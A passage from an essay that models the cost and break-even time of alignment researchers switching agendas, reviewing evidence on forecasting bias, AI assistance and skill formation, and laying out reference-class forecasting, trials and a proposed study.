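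These mistakes affect different terms in the model of switching. The planning fallacy and the expert's guess lead researchers to underestimate the ramp-up constant, τ. The planning fallacy also makes new tools look quicker to build, which lowers the estimate of K. Reading finished papers leads researchers to overestimate the transfer share, s. They also tend to overestimate v, the value of the new agenda, because they hear mostly about its successes.

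The table starts from the earlier example and adds one error at a time. The errors in τ and K are as large as the thesis students' errors, and the sizes of the errors in s and v are guesses.

| Forecast | Break-even (months) |
|---|---|
| No errors: v = 1.3, s = 0.3, τ = 6, K = 2 | about 25 |
| τ = 3.7 | about 18 |
| τ = 3.7, s = 0.5 | about 15 |
| τ = 3.7, s = 0.5, K = 1.2 | about 12 |
| τ = 3.7, s = 0.5, K = 1.2, v = 1.5 | about 7 |

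Each error is plausible, but together they shorten the estimated wait from two years to seven months. The errors in s and τ multiply because the learning loss is v(1 − s)τ, and those two alone reduce the estimated loss from 5.5 months of output to 2.4.

Seven months is also when this researcher's total output is furthest behind what it would have been without the switch. Because they expected to break even by then, they may well give up just as their monthly output overtakes the old rate.

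### When people overestimate the cost

Some people who would gain from a change never make it. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) invited people who couldn't decide about a change, such as leaving a job, to toss a virtual coin for advice, and they made more than 20,000 tosses. Those who were assigned "change" by the toss were more likely to make one, and six months later they were happier on average than those who were assigned "stay".

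Because the coin toss was random, the difference can't come from happier people being bolder. The result suggests that people who are evenly torn tend to be too cautious. But the participants were volunteers, not all of them answered the later surveys, and happiness is a poor measure of research output.

Past spending can also discourage people from switching, though the evidence is mixed. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer describe a theatre that gave a discount to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) looked for the same effect among households in Zambia that had bought a water treatment product, and found no good evidence that paying more led people to use it more.

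A pessimistic forecast can keep a researcher from making a worthwhile switch. If the researcher in the example overestimated τ and K by the same 64%, they would expect to break even after about 40 months. With only 36 months of work ahead, they would stay and forgo the 3.4 months of output that the switch would have gained them.

People who underestimate switching costs discover their mistake when they switch, but those who overestimate them stay put and never find out, because they have nothing to compare their forecast with. Stories about switches that took longer than expected are therefore bound to be more common than stories about wrongly avoided switches, whichever error is more frequent.

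### Learning an unfamiliar library with AI help

Forecasts based on older experience could also be too pessimistic because AI agents have become more capable. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A researcher changing agendas can ask an agent to explain a codebase, rebuild a tool or run a batch of experiments overnight.

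The best experiment on whether this kind of help speeds up learning is small and used a much older model. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

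The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (reported as 17% in the paper). The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to debug.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, by contrast, the group with AI was clearly faster, because several people without it got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, and most of the advantage disappeared. This suggests that AI saves newcomers time on incidental obstacles, which are common when researchers change agendas.

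How people used the assistant seems to affect how much they learned. Four participants who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better learners.

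Anthropic, where Tamkin works, points out that a quiz taken minutes after a task may not predict long-term skill. The participants were also told to work as fast as they could, while a researcher with six months to settle in has more reason to stop and understand the work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of knowledge to be greater with AI agents, which leave the user less to do, but they didn't test any.

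In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused the whole gap. The more relevant finding for forecasting is that people did better with AI than they could without it. A switcher who judges their progress by what they produce with an agent could therefore overestimate what they can do alone.

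*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed a stronger sign of AI-reliant practice gained skill more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The elite users had to qualify under rules that forbid AI, which probably screens out people who let it replace practice. Experienced alignment researchers may resemble this group, though nobody has checked.

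### Speed among people who already know the work

Far more research measures how AI changes the output of people who are already skilled. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which is now mainly of historical interest. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%.

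After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had not noticed that they were slower with it, whereas the thesis students knew when they had missed a predicted date. This is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI has shortened their own ramp-up.

METR then started a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

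METR's other methods give higher figures. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) estimated that seven of METR's technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code, and treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

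In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compares only these two models, so it doesn't show how either compares with no AI at all.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research across the company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

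Speeding up everyone's work with AI doesn't by itself shorten the break-even horizon for switching. The model compares a switcher's output with what they would have produced by staying, and AI raises both. If AI doubles output in both agendas at every level of skill, the horizon doesn't change.

The break-even horizon shortens if AI helps newcomers more than specialists. Several older studies that Shen and Tamkin review found larger gains for less experienced workers. If AI raised a newcomer's output by 50% and a specialist's by 20%, a transfer share of 0.3 would become 0.375, and the first example would break even at about 23 months instead of 25.

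### Faster experiments and the growth of judgment

These studies measure production rather than how quickly a researcher develops research taste, which is probably the slowest part of ramp-up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general gap in the evidence, because records of AI use are far better evidence of how people apply skills they already have than of how they acquire new ones.

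Faster experiments could plausibly help researchers develop judgment faster too, because someone who can test ten ideas in the time three used to take gets more lessons. This should work best in interpretability and evaluations, where experiments can settle many questions. It should help less when researchers have to wait a year to learn whether other people found a result useful.

However, a researcher who reads only an agent's summary may miss an odd detail that would have taught them something. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's speed-up, one commenter wrote that their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. This is a single remark about products, and no experiment has measured whether working with agents improves or worsens research taste.

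Nanda has remarked that his scholars now progress faster, which is informal evidence that ramp-up has shortened. He has supervised dozens of newcomers, so he is well placed to notice. But selection, teaching material and mentoring may all have improved over the same period, and scholars who progress faster towards a paper don't necessarily develop judgment faster.

AI systems may not yet be able to supply the judgment that a newcomer lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on the same questions as two human teams who were preparing conference papers. It did a lot of competent engineering, but neither of its papers made real progress, and experts rejected both. Among other failings, the agent misjudged what would be worth publishing and had trouble abandoning dead ends. Inexperienced researchers make similar mistakes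 when they switch agendas.

Two projects are a small sample, and labs have released stronger models since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that it still cannot.

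AI feedback on research can also be unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, recounts that reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, but that this advantage disappeared after experts carried out both sets. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an adversarial test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers whose experiments were never run. A newcomer who relies on such a reviewer instead of a mentor could get quick answers but learn the wrong lessons.

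In the earlier example, where practical skill grows quickly and judgment slowly, the switch broke even between 32 and 33 months. If AI made the practical skill unnecessary from the first day, the break-even point would fall to about 28 months. Halving the time it takes to acquire judgment would bring it down to about 22.

Cutting K, the time to rebuild the tools, from 2 months to zero would help about as much as halving the time for judgment. Agents are best at writing code to a known specification, so AI has probably already shortened tool replacement more than any other part of a switch.

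## How to estimate the cost of a planned switch

Tools are the easiest part of a switching cost to estimate, because a team can list them. Suppose five interpretability researchers are considering a move to debate experiments, in which a human judges an argument between two AI systems.

### Assets and overlap

The team lists everything it relies on in an ordinary month and marks each item as reusable, adaptable or lost.

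| Asset | Mark | Work needed before the team can do debate experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and access to language models | Reusable | None |
| Software for tracking experiments | Adaptable | 0.5 person-months |
| Labelled prompts | Adaptable | 1 person-month to turn them into questions with known answers |
| Sparse autoencoders | Lost | None, because debate experiments don't use them |
| Sense of which interpretability results to trust | Lost | Years of practice, which belong in s and τ instead of K |

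A lost asset adds to K, the cost of rebuilding tools and data, only if the new agenda needs a replacement. Even if the autoencoders took a year to train, that year is a sunk cost and is not part of K.

The team also needs new software for running debates, which might take 1.5 person-months, and a new system for recruiting human judges, which might take another 1. If a mentor gives up a month as well, that brings the total to 5 person-months, so K is 1 month per researcher.

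The team can estimate the transfer share, s, by asking debate specialists how they divide their time among tasks, then guessing how productive its own members would be at each task on the first day.

| Task in the new agenda | Share of time | Productivity on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and running experiments | 30% | 0.8 |
| Designing debates | 25% | 0.3 |
| Working with human judges | 20% | 0.3 |
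| Analysis and writing | 15% | 0.7 |
| Choosing problems | 10% | 0.2 |

Multiplying each share by its productivity and adding up the results gives s = 0.5. This is probably a little high because the tasks depend on each other, and good code is of little use if it tests a badly chosen question.

For a rougher check on distance, the team can compare the works it cites with those that debate researchers cite, using the cosine measure behind pivot size. It should count individual papers instead of journals, since so much alignment research is on preprint servers. The team can use the result to rank possible agendas by distance, but nobody knows how to convert it into months.

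### What happened to people who made a similar move

The table of tasks describes the team's own plan, and people who look only at their own plan tend to be too optimistic. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a remedy, which is to forecast from the results of similar past projects. They called this the outside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a version for planners known as reference-class forecasting:

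1. Find a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how the results of those projects were distributed.
3. Decide where in that distribution the new project is likely to fall.

Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members each guessed how long the work would take, with answers ranging from 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't thought of them when making the first guess.

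With enough cases, a planner can choose how much risk to accept. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) estimates from past rail projects that a planner would need to raise a cost estimate by 40% to have a 50% chance of staying within the raised figure, and by 68% to have a 90% chance.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method. Most comparisons favoured it over conventional forecasts, but a study of Icelandic roads found no need for it because the existing forecasts were already good, and a study of a large Danish project found no improvement. Among 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed, the method would have prevented some bad dams but also ruled out some worthwhile ones, just as an overly cautious forecast can rule out a worthwhile switch.

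One difficulty for the debate team is finding enough cases. Suppose it finds five people who moved from interpretability to debate. Three reached 90% of a specialist's productivity, after 5, 6 and 7 months, and two gave up. The median for those who succeeded is 6 months, but the median for all five is 7 if we count the two who gave up as taking longer than the others. With s = 0.5, reaching 90% in 7 months implies a ramp-up constant, τ, of about 4.4 months.

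Two failures out of five also suggest that the estimate should include the chance of failure. In the central case below, a researcher who succeeds gains the equivalent of 7.2 months of output on the old agenda over three years. One whose productivity never rises above its first-day level and who goes back after nine months loses about 4.2 months, even if they return at full productivity. With a 40% chance of failure, the expected gain falls to 2.7 months, so the switch is still worth trying. It would stop being worth trying if the chance of failure passed about 63%.

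People who gave up are hard to find because asking around mostly turns up those who stayed. It is better to start from a list made before anyone knew who would stay, such as the members of a training cohort or a team's staff page from three years ago.

Five cases also give little information about extremes. If the next person is no different from the last n, the chance that they do worse than all of them is 1/(n + 1), or one in six when n is 5. The team would need 19 cases to bring that chance down to one in twenty.

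A broader class has more cases, but they are less similar. Cantarelli and colleagues describe planners of fusion power plants who had no earlier plants to learn from, so they used other projects of similar novelty and complexity. The debate team could likewise include people who moved between other experimental agendas, and give the closest moves more weight. It shouldn't rely on one or two memorable stories. Jason Collins, in *The outside view*, cites a 2012 study of private equity decisions in which the outside view beat a few analogies the investors already had in mind.

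The team can also start with an estimate from the past cases and revise it as its own results come in. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a simulation in which this kind of combined forecast had smaller errors than a forecast from either source alone.

### A two-month trial

Two of the five researchers could spend two months on debate, using software borrowed from another group, while the other three continue as before. If debate proved no more valuable than the old agenda, the team would lose about 1.6 person-months of work.

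To measure progress, the team can ask a specialist how long each of the trial tasks would have taken them. At the start, work that would take the specialist five days takes the newcomers ten, so their output is 0.50 of full productivity. Two months later they need ten days for seven days' worth of a specialist's work, which is 0.70. If p₀ is the reading at the start and pₜ is the reading after t months, then

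τ = t / ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − pₜ)]

The gap has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.30, so τ = 2/ln(0.50/0.30), or about 3.9 months. That is close to the 4.4 months from past cases, so the team can reasonably plan on 4.

It should not plan on exactly 4 months, though. If each reading could be off by 0.05 either way, τ could be anywhere from 2.5 to 8 months. The formula also assumes an exponential curve. *An interference adjusted power learning curve* (Peltokorpi et al.) notes that researchers still dispute the shape of individual learning curves, and cites a study in which an exponential fitted better for only about 60% of people. The trial is also likely to make τ look too short, because judgment develops more slowly than practical skill.

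### Why a trial can't reveal v

The specialist's times provided a figure for full productivity, which the newcomers' own output could not. Suppose the team had measured only its own output, using a month of old work as the unit, and found 0.65 at the start and 0.91 after two months. Those two numbers would be consistent with several different paths for its later productivity.

| Final level | τ that fits (months) | Output after 1 month | Output after 12 months |
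|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 3.9 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| 2.0 | 9.3 | 0.79 | 1.63 |

An extra measurement after one month would hardly help, because no team can measure its output to within 0.03. Early data show where the curve starts and how steeply it rises, but they can't distinguish a high ceiling that the team approaches slowly from a low one that it approaches quickly.

Scientists who fit growth curves have the same problem. In a common model of growth, anything still far below its maximum size grows almost exponentially, so early measurements contain no usable information about the maximum (*Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, 2022). *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports a similar result for S-shaped curves, where early data depend on the growth rate but only slightly on the final level.

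Even a perfect measure of final output wouldn't be enough to estimate v, because v also depends on how much the output helps make AI safer. For example, a team can become excellent at running debate experiments that turn out not to help.

The team can get round part of this problem by working out how large v would have to be. Setting the net gain in the switching model to zero gives

v = (T + K) / [T − (1 − s)τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

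With s = 0.5, τ = 4 and K = 1, a team needs v to be at least 1.14 if it expects to spend two years on debate, and at least 1.29 if it expects to spend only one. People find it easier to judge whether another agenda is at least 14% more valuable than their own than to estimate the exact difference.

### Why two weeks is enough for a project but not an agenda

A two-week deadline like the one Google DeepMind's interpretability team sets can work for projects, because they often have a result by then. The team accepts that some areas, such as designing new network architectures, need longer. Whole agendas also need longer, as the team's first six months on sparse autoencoders showed.

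Two weeks also provides almost no information about ramp-up. Starting from 0.50, a researcher with a τ of 2 months would be at 0.61 after two weeks, and one with a τ of 8 months would be at 0.53. After two months they would be at 0.82 and 0.61, a difference a specialist could probably detect.

Some of DeepMind's advice does suit a trial of an agenda. Researchers should fix the length in advance, review the results with somebody outside the project, and extend the deadline at most once. They should also choose a task whose success would change their minds. The debate team, for example, could test whether judges reach more accurate answers with a debate than with a single AI adviser. That would be a better task than getting the software to run, which nobody doubts is possible.

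### The range of results

The team now has enough to work out a range. All three cases assume v = 1.3, and the figures are per researcher.

| Case | s | τ (months) | K | Monthly output passes the old level | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 | After about 2 weeks | About 4 months |
| Central | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | After about 3 months | About 11.5 months |
| Unfavourable | 0.3 | 8 | 2 | After about 9 months | About 30 months |

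The three inputs are probably correlated, since an agenda that uses few of a team's skills will also tend to take longer to learn and need more new tools. This makes the extreme cases more likely than they would be if the inputs varied independently.

The team can find out which input deserves the most attention by changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Break-even (months) |
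|---|---|---|
| v | 1.5 to 1.1 | 7 to 32 |
| τ | 2 to 8 | 8 to 19 |
| s | 0.7 to 0.3 | 8 to 15 |
| K | 0.5 to 2 | 9.5 to 15 |

Of the three costs, τ matters most, and a trial can narrow it down with fairly little effort. But v matters more than any of them, and a trial reveals little about it. Because code is easy to count, a team could easily spend weeks refining its estimate of K, though it would learn more from an afternoon of arguing with a critic of debate.

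For this team, the decision depends mainly on how long it expects to work on debate. If it is confident that v is at least 1.3 and plans to stay for three years, the switch breaks even within that time, even in the unfavourable case. If v is only 1.1, breaking even takes 32 months in the central case and nearly seven years in the unfavourable case.

### Writing the forecast down

Before switching, the team should record its estimates, the date it will check them and what would make it return to its old agenda. After six months, each researcher is expected to be producing about 1.16 times their old output in the central case, 1.28 times in the favourable case and 0.87 times in the unfavourable case.

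Total output will still be about 1.2 months behind at that point. The team should write that down too, so that people are less likely to mistake the expected deficit for a failure. The record also helps prevent a team that is a year behind schedule from wrongly remembering that it expected the delay.

Some of the forecasts should be probabilities of events that an outsider can check, such as a 70% chance that a debate specialist uses one of the team's results within nine months. These can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The 70% forecast would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. One score means little, but an organisation that kept the scores from twenty switches could learn how far to adjust its next forecast and would have a reference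 class for it.

### A public model of moves into AI safety

Unlike the debate team, someone who has to apply for a new job in order to switch also risks not getting one. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models this risk for Alice, an imaginary software engineer in her mid-30s who can afford six months without pay to apply for jobs in AI safety.

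The attempt breaks even when each application has a chance of success of

p = cδ / (aΔ)

Here c is what a year of searching costs Alice, including lost pay, a is the number of suitable jobs that come up in a year, and Δ is how much better the new job would be each year, counting both her income and her impact. The discount rate, δ, measures how much less she values later years. The formula doesn't include how long her savings will last. More savings let her search for longer, which increases the expected gain if the search is worthwhile and the expected loss if it isn't.

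In the post's example, cδ/a is about $690. If the new job were worth $30,000 a year more to Alice, a 2.3% chance of success per application would be enough to justify applying, so it can be rational to try something that will probably fail.

The post also considers whom Alice would displace. If she gets a job that another good applicant would have taken, her impact is only the difference between what she achieves and what that applicant would have achieved. If applicants' abilities follow an exponential distribution, in which outstanding people are rare, that difference is on average equal to the impact of a typical (mean) applicant, however many people apply. If a few applicants are vastly better than the rest, the difference grows with the number of applicants. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. The same reasoning applies to v whenever a switcher takes a scarce position,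 and it usually lowers the estimate.

The switching model covers what the post leaves out. In the post, Alice starts work as soon as she succeeds and is fully productive from her first day, so s = 1 and K = 0. If learning the job instead cancelled her entire first-year gain, then at a discount rate of a third per year, the chance of success she needs would rise by 40%, from 2.3% to 3.2%. The post also assumes that Alice can return to her old job if she fails, which it calls optimistic. It treats each application as an independent try, although someone who is wrong for one job is often wrong for the next.

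An alignment researcher who must change employers to switch agendas needs both models, one for the chance of getting the job and one for the months after they start.

### A study of switching costs in alignment

The post asks organisations to publish acceptance rates, score their own forecasts and survey unsuccessful applicants. Those data would help people like Alice, but measuring what happens after a switch would take a different study, which funders and research organisations could run together.

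Every six months, participating researchers would describe their main work in enough detail to tell interpretability from evaluations. The study would match each researcher who switched agendas with two comparison groups. The first would be researchers with similar experience and recent output who stayed in the old agenda, to estimate what the switcher gave up. The second would be established researchers in the new agenda, whose output would give an estimate of full productivity and so of s and τ.

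Citations arrive too late and miss too much to be the main outcome measure. Specialists could instead rate samples of work without knowing who produced each one or when that person joined the agenda. The study could also record when another group first used a switcher's result, whether a developer changed a model or a test because of it, whether a negative result led others to drop an approach, and how many hours mentors spent helping the switcher.

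Before each switch, the switcher and their new mentor would both forecast how long the switcher's ramp-up will take. Comparing the two forecasts with the actual time would show whether alignment researchers underestimate learning time as much as thesis students do, and whether specialists underestimate it more than newcomers do.

The study would need about 72 matched pairs of researchers to detect a 20% difference in half-yearly output with the usual 80% power. This assumes that output has a standard deviation across researchers of 60% of the mean, and that the output of matched pairs has a correlation of 0.5. No single organisation is likely to have that many switches in a few years.

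Selection bias would be a harder problem than sample size. Researchers often switch because their old work has stalled, so their output may already be falling when they leave. Comparing their output after the switch with their last six months before it would therefore understate the cost of switching, while comparing it with the output of colleagues whose work is going well would overstate the cost. Matching researchers on several years of output would help, but it wouldn't account for whether they privately felt they had run out of ideas.

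Researchers who switch also tend to be those who expect to learn the new agenda quickly, so their ramp-up times would underestimate everyone else's. People who fail may leave alignment altogether and stop answering surveys, so the study should keep following them and pay them for their time. Secrecy could remove other cases, because researchers who move to a company may no longer be able to show raters their work.

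If a funder had more good applicants for switching grants than it could support at once, it could avoid much of this by drawing lots to decide who started immediately and who waited a year. Apart from the switch itself, the two groups would then differ only by chance. The results would describe only people who wanted to switch and could wait. A year is also too short to observe a break-even point that may take two or three years, but it is long enough to measure most of the learning loss.
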